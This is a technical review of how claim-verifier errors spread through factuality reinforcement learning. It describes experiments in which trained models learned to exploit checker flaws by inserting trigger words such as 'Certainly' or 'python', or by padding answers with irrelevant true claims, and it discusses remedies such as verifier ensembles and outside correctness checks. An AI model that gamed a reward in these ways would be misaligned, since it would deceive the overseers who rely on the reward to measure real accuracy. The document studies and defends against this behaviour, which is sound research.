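# Reducing the effect of claim-verifier errors in factuality reinforcement learning

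## How a claim verifier's errors become a model's behaviour

Factuality reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that aim to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, state fewer falsehoods. The model being trained (the policy) writes answers to questions. An automatic claim verifier checks the statements in each answer against documents such as web pages, and training makes answers with good verdicts more likely. The main reason to automate the check is cost. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $4 for a human to verify one long answer, and its own training run needed about 16,000 scores, one for each of four answers to about 4,000 questions.

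The verifier makes mistakes, and the training procedure cannot distinguish its wrong verdicts from its correct ones. A wrong verdict in training not only distorts a score, as it would in a benchmark, but also changes what the model writes next. The change accumulates if similar wording receives the same wrong verdict again.

### From one answer to one update

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and scored its answers with a faster version of VeriScore, an existing method for measuring factuality. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first splits each answer into claims that can be checked one at a time. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. The pipeline then runs Google searches for evidence, and the larger model decides whether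 the evidence for each claim supports it. This takes under 5 seconds per answer, compared with about 2 minutes for the original VeriScore. Speed matters because training has to wait for the scores.

A reward rule turns the verdicts into one number. If the verifier finds F of an answer's T claims supported, the core of the reward is F/(T+1), which is roughly the share of supported claims. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Chen and colleagues also tested adding terms for detail and relevance, because a policy can raise its precision with short or off-topic answers even when every verdict is right. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a graded reward of this type with a binary reward based on whether the response contradicts the retrieved documents.

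In the last step, Chen and colleagues updated the policy using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network, which roughly halves training memory and compute according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Instead, GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares them. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show one group of four answers.

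| Answer | Claims | Verdicts of "supported" | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.727 | +0.142 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0.545 | −0.040 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 0.692 | +0.107 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.210 |

The last column is the advantage. The update makes the text of A and C more probable and that of B and D less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of each update. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Chen and colleagues used a variant without this division. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

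If the verifier wrongly accepts one false claim in answer B, B's count rises to seven, its reward to 0.636, and its advantage from −0.040 to +0.029. Training then reinforces an answer it should have discouraged. Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, the false claim becomes more probable along with the true ones.

Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the objective to keep the policy close to a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For a single token (a word or part of a word), the penalty is approximately β times the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the starting model gave a token probability 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.5, the penalty for writing that token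 is about 3.9β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy exploits errors in a learned reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common guard against reward hacking, but notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. The penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. In one controlled setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it held the policy to the starting model's mix of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

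### False support, false refute and the factor J

A claim verifier can accept a false claim (a false support) or reject a true one (a false refute). We call the share of false claims it accepts s and the share of true claims it rejects r. We assume for now that these errors are random, meaning that among claims with the same truth value, the chance of an error does not depend on anything the policy wrote.

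A true claim then earns credit with probability 1 − r, and a false claim with probability s. If a share a of an answer's claims is true, the expected share of accepted claims is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s = s + (1 − s − r)a.

The factor multiplying a is the signal strength, J = 1 − s − r. With 10% false support and 15% false refute, J is 0.75 and the expected score is 0.10 + 0.75a. An answer whose claims are 90% true scores 0.775 on average, and one whose claims are 50% true scores 0.475. The verifier's errors therefore shrink the difference between the two answers from 0.40 to 0.30. The constant 0.10 has no effect because it is part of every answer's expected score and GRPO subtracts the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the same derivation for rewards on whole responses in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, and add that dividing by the standard deviation introduces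 another factor.

The cancellation depends on the reward rule. If the policy is rewarded for the number of supported claims rather than the fraction of its claims that are supported, each additional false claim adds 0.10 to the reward on average, so padding increases the reward even when false support is purely random.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to some prompt. In the simplest version of their model, with no KL penalty, p changes at the rate

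−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign of this expression. When J is positive, wrong answers die out; when J is zero, nothing moves on average; when J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, then, random errors cost time and leave the destination unchanged. By the paper's rule of thumb, J = 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as a perfect verifier, and J = 0.75 would require about a third more.

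They tested the model on code by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. Unit tests served as the verifier, and training used eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the tests' verdicts at random at chosen rates and repeated each setting five times. Before training, Qwen solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, where the verifier accepted 60% of wrong programs and only 50% of correct ones, the score fell to 0.16%.

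These figures make the direction of the effect clear, but the claim that noisy and clean training end in the same place is supported more by the mathematics than by the experiment, which stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. The claim also assumes that there is no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the starting model. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so training settles closer to the starting model. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy under a KL penalty, and longer training does not recover it.

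J also doesn't distinguish wrong rejections from wrong acceptances. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when all were wrong acceptances, and Rad and colleagues warn that wrong acceptances are more dangerous. The arithmetic results below make this less certain for random errors.

### Errors the policy can reach

Real verifiers seldom err at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic when it depends on the question and the response, for example on a keyword or a format. With such errors, s and r change as the policy changes what it writes, even if the verifier stays the same.

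Some systematic errors are outside the policy's control. For example, if the evidence corpus has an outdated page about one company and the verifier therefore accepts an old headcount, the policy may learn that wrong number, but it cannot carry the error over to questions about other companies. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the equivalent problem in code, where a deployed test suite accepts wrong programs on particular tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leak inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems.

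An exploitable error is a false support tied to a feature that the policy can produce at will, and often enough for training to reinforce it. The feature might be vague phrasing, an attribution to an unnamed expert or a fixed opening. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a judge tended to accept responses that merely opened like reasoning. After training against this judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

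The frequency of a verifier's errors is a poor guide to the damage they do, as two hypothetical verifiers show. The first errs at random, with 20% false support and 15% false refute, so J is 0.65. The second is perfect except that it accepts any claim containing the phrase "it is widely reported". The policy uses the phrase in 1% of its claims, and half of all its claims are true. On a sample of the policy's current output, the second verifier has 1% false support and a J of 0.99, so anyone choosing on that basis would pick it.

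Under the first verifier, a true claim earns 0.85 on average and a false one 0.20, however the policy words them, so only truth raises the reward. Under the second, an ordinary claim earns 0.5 on average and a claim with the phrase earns 1, so training makes the phrase more common. Once the phrase appears in half of all claims, false support has risen from 1% to 50% and J has fallen to 0.5. Once it appears in every claim, J is zero and every answer earns the maximum reward. GRPO then has nothing to learn from, because it learns only from reward differences within each group.

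A phrase must be extremely rare to escape reinforcement. A group of four answers with twenty claims each contains 80 claims, so a phrase that appears in 1% of claims turns up in about 55% of groups. A phrase that appears in one claim in 100,000 would turn up in fewer than one group in a thousand, and training might end before reinforcing it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this feedback mathematically for an idealised training process and a verifier that never rejects a correct response. ("RLVR", reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually refers to training against automatic checks in mathematics and code.) In their analysis, two terms determine whether wrong responses grow as a share of accepted ones. The first is never negative and is proportional to the current share of wrong responses, so, other things equal, each increase strengthens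 the next. The second depends on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted ones. It can be negative enough to make the share of wrong responses fall. An exploitable error may therefore spread or not, depending on what else the policy is learning.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested this dependence on adding and subtracting decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check answers perfectly. They introduced one error at a time into this checker, trained two open models against the faulty version with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured true accuracy on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage correct at the first attempt.

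| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
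| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two rows with 50% random errors both have J = 0.5. For Qwen3, wrong acceptances did slightly more harm than wrong rejections, in line with Rad and colleagues, but for OLMo3, wrong rejections did considerably more harm. It is still unclear which kind of random error does more harm.

Systematic rejections did little damage here because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen3 switched to Chinese and kept improving. Avoidance can do more harm in factuality training, because the policy can stop making true claims of a type that the verifier keeps refuting.

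When the keyword was "Certainly", Qwen3 put it in front of mostly sound working. The reward soon reached its maximum whatever the answer, and progress stalled at 64.3%, not far above the 53.3% that the untrained model reached with less random sampling. When the keyword was "python", the model began to write code it could not run and then state an arbitrary result. Training reinforced the code-writing and weakened its arithmetic.

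To generalise from these cases, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of the outputs that contain it. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany correct answers. They then trained OLMo3 on dozens of three-word triggers, with one run for each. The phrase "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it brought accuracy down to 2%, and the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but occurred in only 5.9% of initial outputs. The policy stopped using the phrase as it learned the arithmetic, and accuracy reached 89%. In the run for "to the result", which was frequent and had a conditional advantage of 0.27, accuracy levelled off at 68%.

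The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the experimenters narrowed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right value, it made strictly fewer errors at the outset but trained worse policies. Whether an error is exploited also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models left its learning curve close to that of the clean run.

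In a variation on the worst case, the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, and training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the keyword at all, and its learning curve stayed close to that of clean training. This is the most encouraging result for remedies, because a remedy may not have to catch every instance of an exploit if it lowers the exploit's average reward enough.

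It is unclear why a 50% reward rate was low enough to keep the models from learning to rely on the keyword. The untrained models solved about a fifth of the problems at the sampling temperature used in training, so a keyword rewarded half the time should at first have brought more reward than solving the problems. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, an explanation that Egashira and colleagues do not give. Perhaps the models learned to solve more than half the problems before the habit could form. The threshold comes from one keyword and one task, so it is not a reliable guide to claim verification.

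None of these experiments trained a model for factuality. Rad and colleagues used code and Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic, and both groups injected errors of their own design into checkers they otherwise trusted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also distinguishes injected errors from those already present in a deployed verifier. A claim verifier has no answer key and judges claims against whatever documents the search returns. Because an answer's reward combines dozens of verdicts, wrongly marking one claim as supported changes the reward less than wrongly accepting a sum does in arithmetic training. However, one misleading document can cause the same error in all the answers of a group. The mechanism these experiments establish also applies to factuality training, which uses the same update rule, but they do not show how often real claim verifiers make exploitable errors or how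 large the resulting loss would be.

### Where a remedy can act

Developers can intervene at each stage of the pipeline. They can have several verifiers judge the same claim, or give a verdict less weight when the verifier is uncertain. The verifier can consult more than one body of documents, so that a gap or an error in one does not by itself determine the verdict. The reward rule can withhold credit unless the evidence for a claim or a response is strong. Developers can also retrain the verifier over time on what the policy has begun to write.

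The remaining option is a check outside the training loop that does not rely on the verifier's verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove that any guarantee requires such a check. Two worlds can have the same verifier, yet every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training produces statistically identical records in both worlds, including the rewards and gradients, so a monitor that reads only those records cannot distinguish them. Correctness labels from outside, even for only a sample of responses, begin to separate the two. These labels can come from human spot checks or, as in a further experiment by Egashira and colleagues, from a trusted verifier that takes over at intervals.

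## Telling verifier exploitation apart from a badly designed reward

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for two different failures. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a keyword, and the models learned to write the keyword. This is verifier exploitation, because the policy gained reward from wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues use the same term for a policy that learns to write short or irrelevant answers because true statements are easy to produce that way. In that case every verdict may be right, and the fault is in the rule that turns verdicts into a reward.

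A more accurate verifier reduces exploitation, but it does not stop a policy from padding its answers with useless true statements. It may even credit more of the padding, because it rejects fewer true claims.

### What a perfect verifier would still reward

Suppose the verifier never errs and the policy writes ten claims about a person, of which five are true. The answer scores 5/11, or 0.45, under the core of Chen and colleagues' reward, F/(T+1). If the policy keeps only the four claims it is surest of, and all four are true, the score rises to 4/5, or 0.80. If it instead keeps all ten and adds ten true statements about the person's profession, the score rises to 15/21, or 0.71.

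More generally, an extra claim with probability q of being supported raises the expected score whenever q is greater than F/(T+1), the answer's current score, whether or not the claim is relevant. This also favors vague claims, because "born in the nineteenth century" is more likely to be supported than "born in 1867". A binary reward that is given only if the evidence supports everything in the response, such as the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), also makes short and vague answers safer.

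Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a lot of detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

### A reward with terms for detail and relevance

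To counter this, Chen and colleagues extended the reward to

F/(T+1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The second term rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each further supported claim adds less. In the third term, B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge is the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes its own answer to the question before comparing the answer with the reference. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The required format is a reasoning section followed by the answer, and a response that breaks it scores −1.

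Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on about 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each as the target. They evaluated the trained models on six benchmarks that call for long answers: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

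| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
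| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers nearly two-thirds of the time. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found that correct but less relevant general statements had inflated both the precision and detail scores. Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by 6.4 points but raised the win rate by 17.5 points, and they chose that version as their main model.

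The size of the relevance bonus helps explain why it works. In an answer of 40 claims, a bonus of 0.1 adds about as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision, enough to outweigh a moderate amount of padding. The effect of the detail term is harder to explain, because at λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance.

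The other results fit the same explanation. Fine-tuning alone had already raised precision to 55.9%, so reinforcement learning contributed about half of the total gain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reached 67.8% precision when the pairs were ranked by precision, but its win rate was 37.8%. The main model's precision rose most on Factory-Hard, from 22.2% to 54.8%, which was also the only benchmark where it lost more comparisons than it won, with a win rate of 47.1%.

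However, a high win rate is weak evidence of factual accuracy. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat the related Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of comparisons, although its precision was 13 points lower. Precision and win rate measure different things, and neither shows whether the verifier's verdicts used to calculate precision were correct.

### How independent the evaluation was, and what verification cost

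For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues replaced their faster verifier with the original VeriScore, which uses its own fine-tuned models to extract and check claims, and the small relevance judge with GPT-4o. They call this partial evidence that the policy had not simply adapted to one judge.

It is only partial because both versions follow the same procedure and search Google for evidence. A misleading page that ranks high in the results can cause the same claim to be wrongly marked as supported in both training and evaluation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may have biased the policy towards the quirks of the verification system, and that they did no human validation because of its cost. They publish no error rates for the verifier and no comparison of the reward with a reference check over the course of training. Some of the 23-point gain in precision could therefore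 come from exploitation, but it is impossible to tell how much from their data.

The processor count is a useful baseline for judging the remedies in later sections. The verifier ran as eight copies of the 70-billion-parameter model on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. Training used another 32 and generating the answers used 8, so verification took 32 of the 72 processors, or 44%, even with the faster version of VeriScore. Adding a second verifier of the same size and speed could bring the total to 104, or less if both verifiers shared the claim-extraction step.

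### An independent rerun

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Chen and colleagues' method along with four others. Their run lasted 400 steps, a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on AlpacaFact prompts, but the number of supported claims fell on both. The reward stayed flat. Amatya and colleagues say these results show the limits of a tenth of the training and do not refute the full method.

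They also checked the answers for filler, meaning claims that are true but do not address the prompt, and found it in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. Answers with more filler earned more reward, even with the relevance term switched on. This confirms that the reward favors padding, but it does not show that training caused the padding, because the other methods that gave long answers produced filler at least as often, in up to 223 of 490 biographies.

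When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact prompts. These drops are upper bounds because, in a human audit, the model that labelled relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

The same comparison includes a clear case of the short-answer failure. FAITH, a method designed for short questions with known answers, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Counting supported claims exposes this failure, but improving the verifier would not.

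### Separating the two failures in one experiment

The clearest example of telling the two apart comes from research outside claim verification. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

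Mahmoud and colleagues did one training run per subject with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference scores that were not used in the reward. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training verifier and combined its verdicts with the same formula, so any difference between their scores came from their verdicts.

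Every 25 training steps, they also identified the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
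| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak medical verifier, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379, levelled off and finished at 0.360. The score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, followed the same pattern, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the same weak verifier, showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate, of about 25 points.

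The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that two thirds of the reward was false. It can rise because wrong credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. Even at the end, the panel rated the policy well above its starting point. The steady rate under the strong verifier does not prove exploitation as this report defines it, because random false supports would also produce a constant share of wrong credits.

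The panel can also be wrong. On answers that medical experts had graded, the strong verifier scored 80.2 on a measure that averages performance on passed and failed criteria, about the same as the panel members, who scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the credits that the strong verifier gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The weak verifier scored 76.3, so a difference of only about four points on fixed answers accompanied a large difference in training.

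To find faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had three models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the final policy of the strong-verifier medical run. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower on conciseness (by 2.91), relevance (1.10) and factual correctness (0.85).

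The likely cause is the makeup of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a named fact or a disclaimer, and only 3.6% to criteria that required the judge to check correctness. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link to the rubrics a correlation because they did not train on rubrics with different weights.

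Replacing the weak medical verifier with the strong one removed more than half of the decline in overall quality, but the policy still finished below its starting point. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and by 0.95 under the strong one.

In factuality training, a claim verifier checks whether each statement is true, which these rubrics rarely required, but not whether it answers the question. The factual decline that Mahmoud and colleagues observed may therefore not carry over to this setting, but their method still applies. Rescoring the policy's answers with more trusted verdicts and the same reward rule reveals exploitation of the verifier. Asking people or strong judges to compare the answers without that rule reveals faults in the rule's design.

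### Measures that would show a remedy working

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rising reward is not evidence of success when there is no exact checker. Its experiments use a task built so that a program can compute the true reward of every output. Factuality training has no such program, so a remedy has to be tested against a reference check.

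The formula from the previous section shows what to look for. With a again the share of true claims, s the false-support rate and r the false-refute rate, the share of claims that the verifier accepts exceeds the true share by

(1 − a)s − ar.

As long as s and r stay constant, this gap shrinks as the policy becomes more truthful. Random errors alone therefore cannot widen the gap while the policy improves. If it does widen, the error rates on the policy's own text have changed.

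A wider gap may be harmless, because a policy can learn to phrase true claims so that the verifier confirms them more easily, which lowers r, the rate at which it rejects true claims. Suppose that s, the rate at which it accepts false claims, is 10%, r is 15% and half of all claims are true, so the verifier accepts 47.5% of claims. Later it accepts 70%, but the reference check still finds half of them true. Had r fallen to zero and s stayed the same, the accepted share would have risen only to 55%, so s must have increased to at least 40%. If the accepted share had instead risen to about 55%, the gap alone could not show whether s had increased, and developers would need to measure both error rates.

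Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward. Rates from a fixed test set are a poor substitute. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, the judge's false-positive rate alone was enough to identify the loophole that the policy exploited first in 6 of 12 runs. Combining that rate with how often the policy produced each pattern was enough in all 12.

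Measuring only at the start and end of a run can still miss the point where correctness peaked. In a simplified simulation by Moya and colleagues, when wrongly accepted responses started at a share of 0.3, correctness first improved and then declined, while the verifier's reward kept rising. At a starting share of 0.1, correctness kept improving, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. A remedy that only delays the decline would look successful if its developers stopped measuring too soon.

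Two tests that require less work can supplement the reference check. The first is to rephrase the policy's outputs without changing their content and score them again. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applied this test to a model that scores steps in mathematical reasoning. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. Accuracy never rose above about 4%, so the rest of the gain was not evidence of correct reasoning either. In claim verification, rephrasing could show whether the verifier rewards wording, but it would miss false claims that rest on bad evidence.

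The other test uses the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers became without it. In all four runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The test could help developers decide when to stop training, but it carries no guarantee because it doesn't use the outside correctness labels that Moya and colleagues proved necessary. Claim verification also has no rubric to show the policy.

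Among factuality studies, *EvidenceRL* (2026) comes closest to comparing a verifier's accuracy before and after training. It trained models to give medical diagnoses and rewarded diagnoses similar enough to the reference answer. A separate judge found that 98.0% of the accepted matches were correct for trained models and 97.2% for untrained ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that training did not exploit the measure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the share of acceptances that are correct also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a policy improves from 50% to 80% correct while that share stays at 98% and the verifier keeps rejecting 10% of correct answers. The proportion of wrong answers it accepts has then risen from about 2% to 7%. *EvidenceRL* also used a second model to rescore how well the answers kept to the evidence, and found a smaller improvement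 in the same direction.

Amatya and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on a claim verifier. Two of them labelled 300 claims from the untrained and trained models without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. The full sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims. If the claims the annotators agreed on were also balanced, the false-support rate was about 4% and the false-refute rate about 27%.

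These figures suggest that VeriScore errs mainly by rejecting true claims, and that the faults Amatya and colleagues found in the rewarded answers come more from the reward's design than from VeriScore wrongly marking claims as supported. But the audit pools all the models, so it cannot show whether the error rates changed during training. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward had also completed only a tenth of the published steps. Chen and colleagues' own model, trained for the full length, had far more opportunity to learn to exploit the verifier's errors, and it has had no comparable audit.

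## Ensembles of verifiers

One way to reduce the effect of a verifier's errors is to add more verifiers. If three verifiers with different weaknesses judge every claim, a phrase that leads one of them to accept a false claim will usually not work on the other two, so the policy gains little by learning it. This assumes that the verifiers make different mistakes. Combining their verdicts does not remove a shared error, in which several verifiers misjudge the same claim. Most measurements of shared errors come from language models used as judges, and most of the training evidence comes from preference training, where a model of human preferences supplies the reward.

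### Rules for combining verdicts

The mean rule gives a claim credit in proportion to the share of verifiers that accept it. A majority rule gives full credit if more than half accept it, and unanimity gives full credit only if all do. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score from any verifier, which is the same as unanimity when the verdicts are yes or no.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the variance of the scores times a coefficient λ, while *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation. The difference matters for yes-or-no verdicts. If one of three verifiers accepts a claim, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so subtracting the standard deviation gives the claim −0.14, which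 is lower than the 0 for a claim that all three reject. Subtracting the variance with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.22.

Suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones. The table shows the error rates of their combined verdict, first when their errors are independent and then when 5% of false claims get past all three. Rejections of true claims are independent in both cases. For the mean, the table shows the average credit that a false claim gains and a true claim loses.

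| Rule | False support, independent errors | False support, 5% shared | False refute | J, independent errors | J, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of three | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Averaging the outputs of three verifiers makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change the signal strength J. Majority voting raises J. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false support from independent errors, but J is lower than with a single verifier because any one of the three can reject a true claim.

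That drawback would be greater for a verifier that already rejects too many true claims. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggested that VeriScore has a false-support rate of about 4% and a false-refute rate of about 27%. If a claim needed the support of all three independent verifiers with those rates, 61% of true claims would be rejected, and J would fall from 0.69 to 0.39. With a majority vote, 18% would be rejected, and J would rise from 0.69 to 0.82.

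J describes random errors, but the main reason to use an ensemble is to weaken exploits. Suppose a phrase makes one of the three verifiers in the table accept any claim, while the other two keep their independent 10% error rates. A false claim with the phrase gets a reward of 1 if the affected verifier is used alone. Its average reward is 0.40 under the mean, 0.19 under a majority and 0.01 under unanimity. An ordinary true claim averages 0.90, 0.97 and 0.73 under the same rules, so it now gets a higher reward than the false claim. Partly reducing the reward for an exploit may be enough, as it was for the keyword in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. But if the phrase works on two of the three verifiers, a majority accepts every claim that contains it.

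### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

In the example with shared errors, each verifier accepts 10% of false claims. Half of these errors are on claims that all three accept, and the rest are independent. Requiring all three to accept a claim then lets through 5.0% of false claims, compared with 0.1% if all errors were independent. Adding verifiers with the same shared errors cannot bring the rate below 5%.

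If the verifiers also share false refutes, requiring unanimity rejects fewer true claims. When all three verifiers reject the same 5% of true claims, the rule rejects 19% of true claims in total instead of 27%. Correlation therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of a strict rule.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, use a standard formula from survey statistics to describe the loss. Let n be the number of verifiers, σ² the variance of each one's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two verifiers. The variance of the mean error is

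σ² × [1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ρ].

A group of independent verifiers would have the same variance if it had

J_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. This is the effective number of verifiers, and despite the letter it has nothing to do with signal strength. With ρ = 0, J_eff equals n. With ρ = 1 it is 1 however many verifiers there are. For any positive ρ it can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 no number of verifiers is worth more than 2.5 independent ones. In the worked example the correlation on false claims is 0.47, and the three verifiers are worth about 1.5.

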